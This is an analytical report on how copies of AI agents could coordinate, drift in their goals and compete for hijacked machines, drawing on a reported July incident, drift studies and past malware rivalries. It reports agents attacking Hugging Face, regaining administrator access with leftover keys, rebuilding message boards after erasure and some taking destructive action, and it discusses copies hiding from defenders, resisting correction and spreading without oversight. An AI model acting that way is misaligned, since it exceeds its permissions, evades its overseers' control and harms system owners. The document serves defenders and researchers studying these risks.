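Hugging Face locked the remaining agents out of its systems on 13 July, which ended that attack but not the agents' other activity. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the service, and used them to regain administrator access. Many of the agents that had done the original work were no longer running, which shows that shared storage can preserve a group's knowledge after its members have gone.

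A security alert that day led OpenAI to the source. On 20 July, it stopped the tests, disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages and cut off their access to the service. By 23 July, it reported that it had shut down all work with the research model and its close relatives, though it found one more version running on 29 July. Because OpenAI took these steps so close together, nobody can tell which would have been enough. But erasing the messages had failed two weeks earlier, and shutting down an agent stops it from building another board.

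OpenAI could stop the agents because it controlled the computers that ran the model. Nobody would have the same control over copies spread across hijacked machines. OpenAI had also given its agents computing power, similar tasks and a service where they could meet, all of which copies on the open internet would have to find for themselves. Such copies would therefore probably be harder to shut down than the agents in the incident, but would also have more trouble finding one another.

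The evidence also comes mainly from one model made by one company. IST notes that the UK AI Security Institute reported "unexpected collaboration between the agents" in separate tests involving Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. This suggests the behaviour is not unique to the July incident, but the phrase alone doesn't show how much the agents cooperated.

There was far too much material for people to read, so Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to analyse it. These copies made mistakes, and the investigators did not notice some of them for some time and could not rule out deliberate deception. The message counts are therefore more reliable than the accounts of why agents acted as they did or how well they worked together. The agents did not find a general way to fool the scorer during the period studied, and some of their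 coordination may have been a distraction.

### Cooperating without messages

Even if defenders could close every channel, copies of the same model might still coordinate to some extent by predicting what the others would do. Suppose there are 1,000 public websites where a copy could leave a message. Two copies that picked a site at random would choose the same one 0.1% of the time. If their shared model led each to pick one particular site 30% of the time, both would pick it 9% of the time.

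The July incident offers some support for this. Agents independently thought of leaving messages in the same service, and two of them separately invented personal mailboxes there within about five hours. Newcomers also understood very short messages that would have puzzled an outsider, perhaps because they were copies of the same model working on similar tasks. But defenders with access to the model could ask it where it would leave a message, just as they computed Conficker's domain names in advance.

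Copies that find one another may still fail to coordinate if their interests conflict. Suppose two copies occupy the same hijacked network and can't communicate. Each can work slowly, to avoid attracting attention, or quickly, to get more done. If both work slowly, each gains 3 points. If both work quickly, the owner soon notices and each gains 1. If only one works quickly, it gains 5 and the slow copy gets nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting (here, working quickly) whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate.

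An agent facing a copy of itself might treat its own choice as evidence about the other's. If it decides to cooperate, its twin has probably decided the same. Let *p* be the chance that the two choices match. Cooperating then gives an expected 3*p* points, because the agent gets 3 if its twin also cooperates and nothing otherwise. Defecting gives

1 × *p* + 5 × (1 − *p*) = 5 − 4*p*.

Cooperating is better when 3*p* is greater than 5 − 4*p*, which happens when *p* is above 5/7, or about 71%. If the copies match 90% of the time, cooperating is worth 2.7 points and defecting 1.4. If they match 60% of the time, cooperating is worth 1.8 and defecting 2.6.

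Philosophers call this way of choosing evidential decision theory. Causal decision theorists object that an agent should consider only what its choice can cause, and its choice can't affect a twin on another machine. On this view, cooperating may be evidence that the twin will cooperate, but it doesn't make the twin do so. If the twin cooperates with probability *q* regardless of what the first agent chooses, then cooperating is worth 3*q* points and defecting is worth 1 + 4*q*, so defecting is always better by 1 + *q* points.

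Evidential theorists reply that two identical agents who accept this argument will get 1 point each, when they could have had 3. Causal theorists can agree that it would be better to have a cooperative twin and still deny that cooperating is a way to get one. Other philosophers argue that exact copies in identical situations carry out the same calculation, so each should choose as if it were deciding for both. This view also favours cooperation, but only to the extent that the calculations are the same.

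Copies of a language model often fall short of that. They have usually read different things since they started, and they normally choose their words partly at random. If two copies each independently cooperated 80% of the time, they would make the same choice in 68% of cases, just below the threshold. And if an agent already knew the 80% figure, it would learn nothing more about its twin from its own choice. Sharing weights does not guarantee cooperation, even for agents that reason evidentially.

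The July incident doesn't settle this question, because the agents could talk to each other and rarely had to compete. One agent's success did not reduce another's score. In the reasoning the investigators quote, agents mention fairness, promises and the good of the group, but not what their own choices suggested about how the other copies would choose. Copies that had to divide scarce computing power might behave differently.

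### Getting in one another's way

Copies with the same goal can still spoil one another's work. They might change the same file, use up the same machine's resources or alert its owner while another copy is trying to stay hidden. The July agents had many such accidents even though they had a board for preventing them.

One agent asked others to leave a shared file alone, then discovered that somebody had overwritten it. Another announced a risky plan and promised to stop if anyone objected, but allowed only about 40 seconds for a reply. At Hugging Face, the programs that one agent had left running on captured machines sent so many reports that they blocked another group's commands, and that agent ignored requests to pause. Agents also spread mistaken predictions about when their environments would restart, which led others to rush their plans.

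Sometimes the rules worked well. One team had agreed that only a certain agent could replace a shared file. When the file disappeared and that agent didn't answer, a teammate looked up how the group had handled an earlier case, announced a countdown and waited for objections. None came, so it restored the file from a backup. The first agent later returned and thanked it. The teammate had to wait for replies and consult a record of past decisions, and both would be harder if the copies could rarely communicate.

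Some conflicts were deliberate. Some agents refused to take part in the attack because they considered it unethical, and OpenAI reports that some took destructive action to stop others from transferring private data. These agents had similar tasks and mostly the same weights, but they disagreed about what they should do.

Without a shared record, copies would also waste effort. If 20 copies each chose one of 33 machines at random, they would attack only about 15 different machines on average. Copies that preferred the same kinds of targets would overlap even more. Repeated attempts can help, as they did for the worm built by Guan and colleagues, but isolated copies could not tell when they were repeating one another's work.

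Every additional copy also increases the risk of discovery for the rest. Suppose each copy on a network has a 2% chance per day of setting off an alarm that leads defenders to search every machine. If the copies' mistakes are independent, the chance of a day without an alarm is 98% for one copy, 67% for 20 and 13% for 100. The copies could lower the risk by agreeing that most will stay inactive, but they would have to communicate to decide which ones, and defenders could look for those messages.

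## Whether copies drift apart in their goals

Copies that can exchange messages may still fail to act together if they stop pursuing the same goal. The July agents disagreed about the attack on Hugging Face within about a week, and copies that ran for months would have far more time for their goals to diverge.

Goal drift happens when an agent moves away from its original goal over time. Copies of an agent diverge only if their goals drift in different ways. If they all drift in the same way, they end up sharing a new goal.

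### Five ways for copies to differ

A model's weights normally stay fixed while it runs, so copies with the same weights differ mainly because they read different text. That text includes their instructions, the notes they have saved and whatever has happened in the current session. Copies can also change their weights through further training, or switch to another model.

| What differs | Example | How to undo it |
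|---|---|---|
| Instructions | A copy leaves out a condition when it passes on its goal | Put the original text back |
| Memory | A copy saves a note that a certain shortcut works | Delete the notes or restore an earlier version |
| Local experience | One copy spends a week on a hospital's network, another on a university's | Start a new session without the old history |
| Further training | A copy adjusts its weights using records of its own work | Load the original weights |
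| Replacement of the model | A copy switches to a smaller model to save computing power | Switch back, and check the notes the other model left |

Anyone who has access to the machine and an unaltered original can reverse all five. Copies with no operator to do this would have to keep the originals themselves and agree on which version was right.

### Drift in a simulated investment fund

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put agents in charge of a simulated investment fund. They told each agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The agent then received news articles and emails that pushed it towards the other goal without ordering it to change. A drift score, from 0 for no drift to 1 for complete drift, measured how much less of its money the agent put into stocks that suited its assigned goal than it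 did without this pressure.

All four models drifted. When the instructions only stated the goal, agents told to seek profits scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and those told to cut emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Telling agents to completely ignore the competing goal reduced drift significantly.

In another version, agents had to pursue profits for a while and then return to cutting emissions. The researchers were looking for early signs of "intrinsification", in which an agent adopts a means to its goal as a permanent goal. The longer the agents had pursued profits, the more they drifted. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 simulated quarters, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet largely kept to its goal even after 64. A self-spreading agent could drift in a similar way, because it has to collect machines before it can do much else, and it might keep collecting them after it has enough.

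The agents may have drifted because models tend to continue patterns in their own history. When the temporary phase was filled with meaningless replies, agents drifted more the longer it lasted, but a single block of filler text of the same length had much less effect. This explanation is tentative because most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant.

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran newer models in the same simulation and found almost no drift over 30 steps in models such as GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B. They then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted the drift and generally made it worse. Across all versions of this test, only GPT-5.1 consistently stayed on its assigned goal.

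A copy that switches to a better model could therefore inherit the old model's drift along with its records. The size of this effect depends on the setting. When Menon and colleagues repeated the test in a simulated emergency room, most models recovered the original goal.

### The direction of drift

Copies of one model may drift in the same direction because they share tendencies from training. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a rule to follow over 12 tasks and planted arguments against it in the code comments. When the rule put efficiency ahead of security, GPT-5 mini was breaking it in all ten runs by the ninth task. It drifted far less when the rule favoured security and the comments favoured efficiency.

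Different models sometimes drifted in different directions. Comments about privacy led GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 to break a rule that favoured usefulness, while Grok Code Fast 1 was more easily led to give up privacy. The programs were small and the rules forced a choice between two values, so real work might produce less drift. But the results suggest that a population using several models would diverge more than one that kept the same weights.

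### What memory adds

Even copies of the same model can drift apart if they save different memories. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave agents stored preferences, such as impatience or concern about costs, and then tasks where these didn't apply. The preferences still affected the tool settings the agents chose. Across eight models, choices got worse in 38 to 83% of cases, compared with 5 to 12% when the memories were neutral.

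Those agents still had the same goals, but memory can also weaken the limits on what an agent will do. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) describes tests in which agents with no memory did nothing unsafe, but some that used records of past work did. One agent behaved stably until round 60, when its safety suddenly collapsed. The researchers think particular incidents can trigger such a collapse. If so, two copies could behave alike for weeks until one of them encountered such an incident.

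Agents also lose information when they repeatedly summarise their notes to save space. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) discusses this as a cause of drift. Suppose each summary has a 5% chance of dropping a condition such as "stop when the report is finished". After 20 summaries, about 36% of the copies (0.95^20) would still have it.

Further training can have a similar effect on the weights. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) reports that agents trained on their own output become less likely to refuse unsafe requests. Training usually takes more computing power than running a model, so copies on a few hijacked machines would probably change through their notes first.

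### Whether restoring the instructions works

*The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) describes a software fault that provided a useful test of this in a personal assistant named Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5. The software supplied the instructions describing Paul at the start of a session but left them out of later turns, although the conversation history remained. After a series of automated check-ins, the agent began treating Paul as somebody else.

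When Fraile Navarro recreated the fault, 37 of 40 sessions went wrong in this or a related way, compared with none of the 20 in which the instructions were always present. Restoring the instructions partway through a conversation made the agent act as Paul again in all five tests. Arguing with the agent was less reliable. In a later test, 18 agents seemed to have recovered after a user corrected them, but only one of them still identified itself as Paul when asked.

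The experiment measured which identity an agent adopted, which is only indirect evidence about its goals. The agents that stopped identifying as Paul mostly called themselves Claude, the model's default identity. *Measuring What Persists* (2026) similarly describes long sessions making agents' behaviour more generic. Copies that lost their separate instructions might therefore become more alike rather than drift apart.

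Someone trying to correct a copy may need to clear its history as well as restore its instructions. Menon and colleagues replaced an agent's goal with the opposite one after 15 steps but left the record of its earlier work in place. The GPT and Gemini models switched goals immediately, while Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch.

### When some variants spread faster

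The goals of a population can also shift without the goals of any single copy changing. If copies differ and some spread faster, the faster ones become more common, whatever their original goal. This happened with WannaCry, whose most widespread versions could no longer encrypt files, the worm's original purpose.

Suppose an AI copy that spends all its effort on spreading grows by 12% a week, while one that spends a sixth of its effort on its assigned job grows by 10%. If the pure spreaders start as 1% of the population, there is one of them for every 99 others. Each week that ratio grows by a factor of 1.12/1.10, so the two groups are equal after *t* weeks, where

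(1/99) × (1.12/1.10)^*t* = 1, or *t* = ln 99 / ln(1.12/1.10) ≈ 255.

The takeover would reach the halfway point after almost five years. By then, the 99 original copies would have had to grow to more than three trillion, so the population would run out of machines long before that. Selection could continue afterward as copies replaced lost ones, but its speed would depend on how often machines passed from one copy to another. Over five years, switching to new models would probably change the copies more than selection for this small advantage would.

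A variant with a large advantage spreads much faster. If it triples every week while the rest double, its ratio to the rest grows by a factor of 1.5 each week, and it reaches half the population in about 11 weeks. By then the original 99 copies would have grown to only about 250,000, which is more plausible. A variant might gain such an advantage by finding a new way into a common type of machine.

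Many variants would disappear before any of this happened. If each copy leaves an average of 1.1 successors, and the number follows a Poisson distribution, a line that starts with one copy has about an 82% chance of dying out. The calculation of 255 weeks also assumes a fixed difference in speed, but slower copies could adopt the variant's new way into machines and catch up without adopting its goal.

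### Whether natural selection applies to AI

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI systems will meet the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: they will differ from one another, later ones will resemble earlier ones, and some will spread faster than others. He expects selection to favour selfish AI systems, meaning those that behave in ways that help them spread at others' expense, whether or not they intend to. For example, an AI whose rule is to avoid getting caught breaking the law has more options than one whose rule is never to break it.

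Hendrycks is mostly concerned with how companies and governments choose which AI systems to use. In 2026, some AI safety researchers applied the argument to "personality self-replicators", agents that spread by copying the text files that hold their instructions, character and memories. They were considering agents built with OpenClaw, a free program that connects a language model to tools. These files, which distinguish one agent from another, take up about 50 KB; a 20 GB model is 400,000 times larger. The agent can download the rest of its software and pay a company to run the model.

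These agents could vary easily, because changing one means editing a text file. An agent could also work out what would help it spread and make that change in its successor, rather than relying on chance. But the researchers who raised the danger thought early versions would depend on the few companies with good enough models, which could cut them off. Others pointed out that a model's training limits how far a text file can change its behaviour.

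In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich reply to Hendrycks that AI development can meet Lewontin's minimum conditions without being much like evolution in the wild. Evolution needs a source of variation, and most computer viruses have none because they copy themselves exactly. Even after cells repair most errors, DNA copying can leave up to about one mutation per ten billion units. At that rate, copying a 20 GB model would introduce about 16 wrong bits out of 160 billion, and a routine check would catch them.

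Such a check compares short digital fingerprints of the two files. Copies could use the same method to confirm that their weights and original instructions had not changed. But keeping their memory fixed would remove its main benefit, learning from experience. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, describing a 2026 paper on "evolvable AI", notes that AI systems, unlike most living things, could pass on traits acquired during use. Exact copying would then preserve changes in a copy's memory as faithfully as the original goal.

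Boudry and Friederich's main objection is that people choose which AI systems to reproduce, much as breeders choose tame animals, so competition between systems need not produce selfish ones. This is a good answer for commercial products but offers little reassurance about copies that spread without supervision. Boudry and Friederich accept that superintelligent AI systems that "go feral" and reproduce on their own could be very dangerous.

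An agent might also protect its goal deliberately, because a successor with a different goal would be less likely to achieve the original one. Arike and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which models sometimes tried, without being told to, to stop people from changing the models' values. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry regards as contested the general argument that intelligent systems will seek to preserve themselves.

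Even an agent that tried to protect its goal might fail. Menon and colleagues found that some models recognised the correct goal after taking over from GPT-4o mini but did not pursue it effectively. Goal protection could also make divergence permanent, because once two copies had different goals, each would have a reason to resist correction by the other.

Selection is therefore most likely to change the goals of copies that survive a long time, keep changing their notes and differ greatly in how fast they spread. Early copies that last only weeks are more likely to drift apart because they have different memories or use different models.

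### What divergence would mean for defenders

Copies with different goals would be less dangerous as a group. They would have less reason to share tools, accept one another's instructions or stop running for the sake of the others, and they might fight over machines. An operation that needed many of them at once could fail because too few agreed to take part.

But cleaning them up could be harder. Hendrycks compares variation among AI systems to a farmer planting several kinds of seed so that one disease can't destroy the whole field. Suppose defenders find a trick that shuts down 99% of the copies, but something in the instructions of the other 1% protects them. If the survivors double every week, the population will return to its former size in less than seven weeks, and the trick will no longer work on any of the copies.

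How much defenders could learn about the other copies by studying a captured one would depend on what had changed. Copies with different notes but the same weights would probably still share many of the model's weaknesses, so experiments on one copy would remain useful, even if they revealed less about the others' plans. If some copies had switched to another model, defenders would need to capture and study one of those too.

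## Rival malware and competition for the same machines

Copies of an AI agent that developed different goals might compete for the machines they run on. Nobody has observed this, but makers of ordinary malware have been programming it to remove rival malware for more than twenty years. Those cases give some idea of whether the owners of infected machines benefit when two infections compete.

### Email worms and banking programs

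In early 2004, the MyDoom, Netsky and Bagle (also spelled Beagle) families of worm were spreading by email. Gordon (2004), in *Lessons from Virus Developers*, writes that they accounted for more virus activity in two months than all malicious code had in the previous year. An analyst at the security company Sophos told the NZ Herald that spammers were probably behind MyDoom and Bagle, because many versions left a backdoor that could be used to send spam. He thought Netsky's author was not after money.

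Around the start of March, three new versions of Netsky appeared that were designed to remove MyDoom and Bagle. The Register's *War of the worms turns into war of words* (2004) reports that MyDoom's makers responded with a version that Netsky could not disable. Silicon Republic's *It's war as worm writers trade secret insults in code* (2004) reports that Bagle's makers released nine versions in about five days, and that one contained the message "don't ruin our business".

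An executive at one antivirus company wondered whether the malware writers had staged the feud to hide what they were really doing. A researcher at the security company McAfee told Network Computing that users were the ones who suffered from the feud, with new variants sometimes appearing two or three times a day.

It is hard to tell whether Netsky reduced infections by the other worms. Bagle's makers set many early versions to stop within days or weeks, so those versions could have disappeared without Netsky. MyDoom survived, and ITPro's *Fastest-spreading email worm 'MyDoom' turns five* quotes a researcher who was still intercepting small numbers of its variants five years after it appeared.

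Zeus and SpyEye, two programs for stealing banking passwords, competed for customers as well as computers. Their developers sold them to other criminals as kits for building botnets. In 2010, SpyEye's developer added an option called "Kill Zeus", which was supposed to delete Zeus from a computer. Infosecurity Magazine's *SpyEye continues battle of the botnets* notes that the security company Symantec had not yet confirmed that it worked. The option was useful in advertising whether or not it did. Finextra's *Mother of all mergers* cites figures showing one new SpyEye server for every two new Zeus servers. Zeus was clearly still in use, though server counts don't show which program had infected more computers.

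The rivalry between SpyEye and Zeus ended in a merger. KrebsOnSecurity's *SpyEye v. ZeuS Rivalry Ends in Quiet Merger* (2010) reported in October that the public feud had died down and that people in the criminal underground were discussing a plan to stop developing Zeus and merge its code into SpyEye. Some criminals suspected propaganda, but about three months later KrebsOnSecurity described early versions of a hybrid. The merger stopped the two malware authors from competing, but it did not help people whose computers were infected. Zeus also survived the merger, and GameOver Zeus appeared in September 2011.

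### Mirai and its descendants

Mirai, which appeared in 2016, infected cameras, routers and similar devices by trying common passwords. It then closed the remote-login services that other malware could have used to get in. Restarting a device removed Mirai but left the device vulnerable again.

eSecurity Planet's *New Research Sheds Light on the Mirai Botnet* gives a total of 200,000 to 300,000 infected devices at the end of September 2016. Mirai's source code then became public, and many people used it to start their own botnets. In IBTimes UK's *Mirai botnet hackers unleash cyber turf war*, the security chief of a large network company describes a "turf war" that October. The total rose to 600,000 by the end of November, then fell to about 100,000 by the end of February. Operators were competing during both the rise and the fall, so competition alone explains neither.

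Griffioen (2022), in *Cyber Threat Intelligence*, measured the contest much more closely in early 2018. He used 7,500 honeypots, which are decoy devices that record attacks, and about 65,000 unused internet addresses. A flaw in Mirai's random-number generator let him calculate when each device was infected, and he identified the attacking variant from the malware's commands. He found 39 variants on about 204,000 infected devices.

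New infections averaged about 27,200 a day and removals about 26,800, so the total number of infections hardly changed. About 88.5% of new infections were on devices that malware had exploited before. Griffioen calls the competition "largely a zero-sum game", in which one variant could grow only if others shrank.

That description fits the variants' shares of the total better than it fits individual devices. About 175,000 devices carried only one variant throughout the study, while 28,000, or one in seven, switched variants at least once. The same variant carried out most reinfections after a restart, taking an average of 1.5 hours, compared with 33 hours for reinfections in general. Mirai's bots reported every working password to their command server, so an operator could return to a lost device without searching for it. Griffioen suspects that operators did this but could not prove it from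 outside.

Locking out rivals did not always work. About 8.9% of infected devices carried more than one variant at once, mostly because Mirai's original author had overlooked a second login route. The makers of two variants, Masuta and Sora, fixed this, and Griffioen never found a rival running alongside them. On one provider's network, though, devices infected with Masuta restarted after an average of 32 minutes, possibly because the malware was incompatible with them, and other malware could then infect them.

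Two other programs from the same period affected rivals in ways other than taking their machines. Hajime entered many of the same kinds of device as Mirai and closed services that Mirai used, but it had no known function for attacking websites. BrickerBot reduced the number of machines available to botnets, but only by destroying people's property, because it damaged poorly protected devices until they stopped working.

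### A model of two populations

Ecologists use a simple model for two species that compete for the same food, and it also works for two kinds of malware. Let *N*₁ and *N*₂ be the numbers of infections of each kind, *K* the number of usable machines, and *r*₁ and *r*₂ the rates at which the two populations grow when machines are plentiful. Then

d*N*₁/dt = *r*₁*N*₁(1 − (*N*₁ + α*N*₂)/*K*)

d*N*₂/dt = *r*₂*N*₂(1 − (*N*₂ + α*N*₁)/*K*).

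The number α is how much one rival infection slows a population's growth, relative to one more infection of the same kind. If α is 0.5, two rival infections slow growth as much as one of the population's own. Both populations stop growing when *N*₁ + α*N*₂ and *N*₂ + α*N*₁ both equal *K*, which happens when each has *K*/(1 + α) infections.

The table shows what happens with 1,000 usable machines if both populations grow at the same rate.

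| α | Outcome | Total infections at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Each grows as if it were alone | 2,000 |
| 0.5 | Both settle at about 667 | 1,333 |
| 1 | They divide the machines in proportion to their starting numbers | 1,000 |
| 2 | The larger population takes every machine and the smaller dies out | 1,000 |

The total can be higher than 1,000 because one machine can carry two infections. *Malware static analysis and DDoS capabilities detection* (2018) notes that a single device sometimes works for several criminals at once, if their programs are compatible. This is easiest when each program uses few of the machine's resources and is designed to go unnoticed. When α is 0.5, at least 333 machines must carry both infections.

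Programs that mine cryptocurrency are much less compatible, because each tries to use all the processing power it can get. Two miners on one machine slow each other down, so their makers commonly program them to stop any other miners they find. If the programs also lock each other out, a rival does more harm than another copy of the same program, and α is above 1.

Rivalry reduces the total most when α is high and neither side has won. With α at 2, two equal populations would hold 333 machines each, a third fewer in total than one population would hold alone. But this balance is unstable. If both grow at 0.5 a day and one is ahead by ten machines, it will hold nearly all 1,000 after about a month. The early leader usually wins, but a faster-growing rival can overtake it.

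When only one program removes the other, the model needs a separate α for each program's effect on its rival. If SpyEye harmed Zeus more than another Zeus infection would, and Zeus harmed SpyEye less than another SpyEye infection would, the model predicts that SpyEye would eventually drive Zeus out. That did not happen, at least before the merger. Buyers could leave out the removal option, and the two kits may often have reached different computers.

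### Finding machines that nobody else has

Competition gives malware authors a reason to look for more usable machines, whereas the model treats the number as fixed. Masuta's makers added the default password for an old video recorder that other variants did not try. In one day, Masuta infected 2,645 devices in Vietnam, which increased the botnet from 810 to 3,455 devices. Griffioen and his co-authors also found in *Examining mirai's battle over the internet of things* that malware authors copied their competitors' strategies over time, so a method that gave one botnet an advantage could later help others grow.

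By 2022, two of Mirai's descendants, Hajime and Mozi, were hardly competing. In *The End of the Canonical IoT Botnet*, Böck, Sundermann and colleagues (2023) tracked both for eight months and found an average of about 14,000 Hajime bots and 17,000 Mozi bots a day. Hajime had 10 ways into devices and Mozi had 15, but they shared only four. On any day, fewer than 1% of the infected addresses had both bots.

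Most of that small overlap was probably not competition either. Hajime and Mozi each close the weak points they use, so they should rarely infect the same device at the same time. If an address switched from Hajime to Mozi and back to Hajime, Böck and colleagues assumed that two devices were sharing it. They counted a possible takeover only when one botnet replaced the other within six hours, with no sign of both being active at once. This left 611 possible takeovers among 16,221 addresses, and some of those may have been devices that had changed address.

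Böck and colleagues suggest that the operators deliberately avoided each other's methods to keep machines for themselves. They offer no direct evidence, and the operators may just have known about different devices. Both botnets persisted even though each could shut the other out, and together they infected more devices than either did alone.

Something similar happened on a larger scale in 2025. Chris Formosa, a researcher at Lumen, told CyberScoop that the seizure of the Rapper Bot botnet and the arrest of its alleged leader in August had made it easier for two other botnets, Aisuru and Kimwolf, to grow. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reports that XLab found "definitive evidence" that the same criminals were behind both. Kimwolf specialised in cheap Android television boxes and infected more than two million of them. Formosa called these boxes an "untapped population" that no other botnet had been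 able to reach.

Many of these boxes came with software for a residential proxy service, which sells customers the use of other people's home internet connections. According to KrebsOnSecurity's account of Kimwolf's growth (2026), the services did too little to stop customers from reaching other devices in the same home. Botnet operators rented access to such boxes and used them to find more devices to infect (The Hacker News, 2026). In this case, one unwanted program helped another spread, which corresponds to a negative α.

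Kimwolf's advantage did not last. Lumen told The Hacker News that the operators of JackSkid and Mossad had adopted the method to "sweep up those bots for their own use". JackSkid's daily victims reached 250,000 on 8 March 2026, less than two weeks before the police seizures. The published counts don't show how many of these devices had belonged to Kimwolf, so it is unclear whether JackSkid mainly took over its rival's machines or found new ones.

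In July 2026, the FBI and Google also disrupted NetNut, a proxy network of more than two million devices. Researchers had documented people using NetNut to infect devices with variants of Mirai (Poireault, 2026, *FBI, Google Take Down NetNut Proxy Network Used by Cyber Threat Actors*). Removing a proxy network like this could therefore slow several botnets at once, whereas removing one botnet may leave more machines for the others.

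The model illustrates how large that second effect could be. Suppose two botnets have settled at 667 infections each, with α at 0.5, and police remove one completely without securing the machines. The other can then grow to 1,000, so removing 667 infections lowers the total by only 333. With α at 1, the surviving botnet would eventually replace every infection the police removed.

### Why AI copies might fight

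Copies of an AI agent could probably share most kinds of machine more easily than two miners could, because a program that only sends requests to a reasoning node uses little of its host's resources. Machines able to run the model would be scarce. In the network built by Guan and colleagues, only five of the 33 machines had a suitable GPU. Two populations could both have spread across the other 28 but would have had to compete for the five with GPUs.

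How much two populations of copies competed would also depend on which models they used. A GPU with 80 GB of memory cannot hold two different 50 GB models at once. Copies that use the same model can share one running instance of it, although each waits longer for answers. Populations using different models would therefore have more reason to remove each other.

They would also have a reason to attack first. A rival that captured all of a population's reasoning nodes would stop that population's copies on weaker machines from making decisions, and could then use the nodes for its own copies. One successful attack on a node could do far more harm than ordinary crowding, so α for such populations might be well above 1.

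A fight is most likely if different people release the agents. Malware authors have repeatedly programmed their malware to remove competitors, and someone releasing an AI worm could include the same instruction, so the agents would not need to develop hostility of their own. Netsky had a fixed routine for removing two families of worm, but an agent might work out how to remove a rival its maker had never seen.

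### Why they might not

Copies that share a goal have much less to gain from fighting over a GPU than rival malware does, because either copy would use it toward that goal. They may still get in each other's way by accident, as the agents in the July incident did.

Copies with different goals could also divide the machines between them. Suppose two equally strong populations reach a network with ten GPU machines. If they fight, each has a 50% chance of winning, but there is a 40% chance that the owner notices and removes both. Each can therefore expect

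10 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 3 machines.

If the two sides could share the network without the owner noticing, any division that gave each more than three machines would be better for both than fighting. An even split would give them five each.

This is a standard argument in the study of war. Because fighting causes losses, there is usually a settlement that both sides should prefer. Wars happen anyway, and some of the reasons, such as overconfidence, would also apply to AI copies. If each population thought it had a 90% chance of winning, each would expect to gain 5.4 machines from a fight, and no division of ten machines could give both that many. Copies of the same model might be especially prone to overconfidence because they could all overestimate themselves in the same way.

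Each side also has no guarantee that the other will keep its promises. A population that agreed to take five machines could break the agreement once it had grown stronger. AI agents might have an advantage over people here because they can show each other their instructions, but an agent would have trouble checking that a program on a distant machine was following them.

The developers of Zeus and SpyEye apparently reached an agreement, so mutual suspicion does not always prevent one. But they knew each other's work and could exchange money and code. AI copies on hijacked machines might have less to trade and fewer ways to punish a partner that cheated. On the other hand, they could exchange offers much faster than people do, and both sides would have reason to avoid attracting defenders' attention.

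The July incident provides little evidence about which of these forces would be stronger, because its agents rarely had to compete. Even their destructive conflicts were over private data, not computing power.

### How to tell which would happen

Researchers could test this on an isolated network by releasing one population alone to see how many machines it could hold, then releasing it again with a second population present. They would need to compare populations with the same goal and model, with different goals but the same model, and with different models. They would also need to run trials with and without communication between the two populations.

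If the populations were evenly matched and settled at similar sizes, the results would give an estimate of α. Rearranging *N* = *K*/(1 + α) gives

α = *K*/*N* − 1.

A population that held 20 machines alone and 16 in competition would have an α of 0.25, which suggests that the two populations could mostly coexist. If it held only 10 in competition, α would be 1.

The numbers alone would not show why the populations had settled there. Two populations with ten machines each might have agreed to divide the network, or they might have fought until neither could gain more. The agents' records would help distinguish these cases, because bargaining should leave offers, agreed boundaries and machines that one side could have taken but did not, while fighting should leave deleted programs, changed passwords and machines that were repeatedly taken and retaken.

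Researchers would also have to separate deliberate attacks from accidents, such as an agent deleting a rival's program to free up memory without knowing what it was. Running some trials with plenty of spare GPUs would help, because conflict over computing power should become rarer while conflict over goals should continue. Neither Guan and colleagues nor Air and colleagues included a competing population in their experiments, so even the basic measurements are missing.

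The same evidence would be harder to collect on the internet. Böck and colleagues had to rule out shared and changing addresses before they could count a case as even a possible takeover. Investigators would also need to tell two AI populations apart, even though the copies might change their own code and methods.

### Why rivalry is a poor defence

Even a fierce conflict between AI populations might do little to help the owners of the machines they were using. The winner would keep the captured machines, and it would probably be the population better at finding them, holding them and keeping others out. Like Welchia, the worm that removed Blaster, the winner could also cause damage. An agent that expected to lose a machine might delete the owner's files to deny them to a rival.

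Conflict could still give defenders more time. Suppose a population of ten AI copies grows at 0.5 a day, with room for 1,000, and would normally reach 900 in about 14 days. If fighting took up half its effort and halved its growth rate, it would take about 27 days. Defenders who noticed the outbreak would have nearly two more weeks to secure machines. If they did nothing, the population would still reach 900.

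## Which defences remain against copies without a leader

Without a command server to seize, defenders would have to use any extra time to take away other things the copies need, such as ways into new machines, stolen passwords, computing power or contact with one another. They might also find a flaw that all the copies share.

### Patching against many methods

Patching was effective against Slammer and Blaster because each relied on a single software flaw. A worm that works out its own attacks needs only one weakness that the owner has missed, which could be an unpatched program, an easy password or a badly set permission. Suppose each machine has *k* weaknesses, and owners close each one with probability 0.9, independently of the others. A machine is safe only if its owner has closed them all, so the share of machines left open is

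1 − 0.9^*k*.

The share is 10% for one weakness, 41% for five and 65% for ten. With five weaknesses, owners would have to close each one about 98% of the time to bring the share back down to 10%.

The number of methods a worm can use to break in could decide whether an outbreak dies out. In the epidemic model used earlier for Code Red, with an infection rate of 0.5 a day and a cleaning rate of 0.1, a worm dies out if fewer than 20% of machines are open to it. A worm with one method would die out if 10% of machines were open to it. With five such methods, 41% of machines would be open, and the infection would level off at about 21% of all machines, even though owners had been just as careful with each weakness.

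The calculation assumes that owners who miss one weakness are no more likely to miss another, but careless owners probably miss several. If the same 10% of owners closed none of their weaknesses and the rest closed all of them, the share left open would stay at 10% however many methods the worm had. Real networks are likely to fall between these two cases. A worm must also exploit the weaknesses it finds, and the one built by Guan and colleagues failed in more than half of its attempts.

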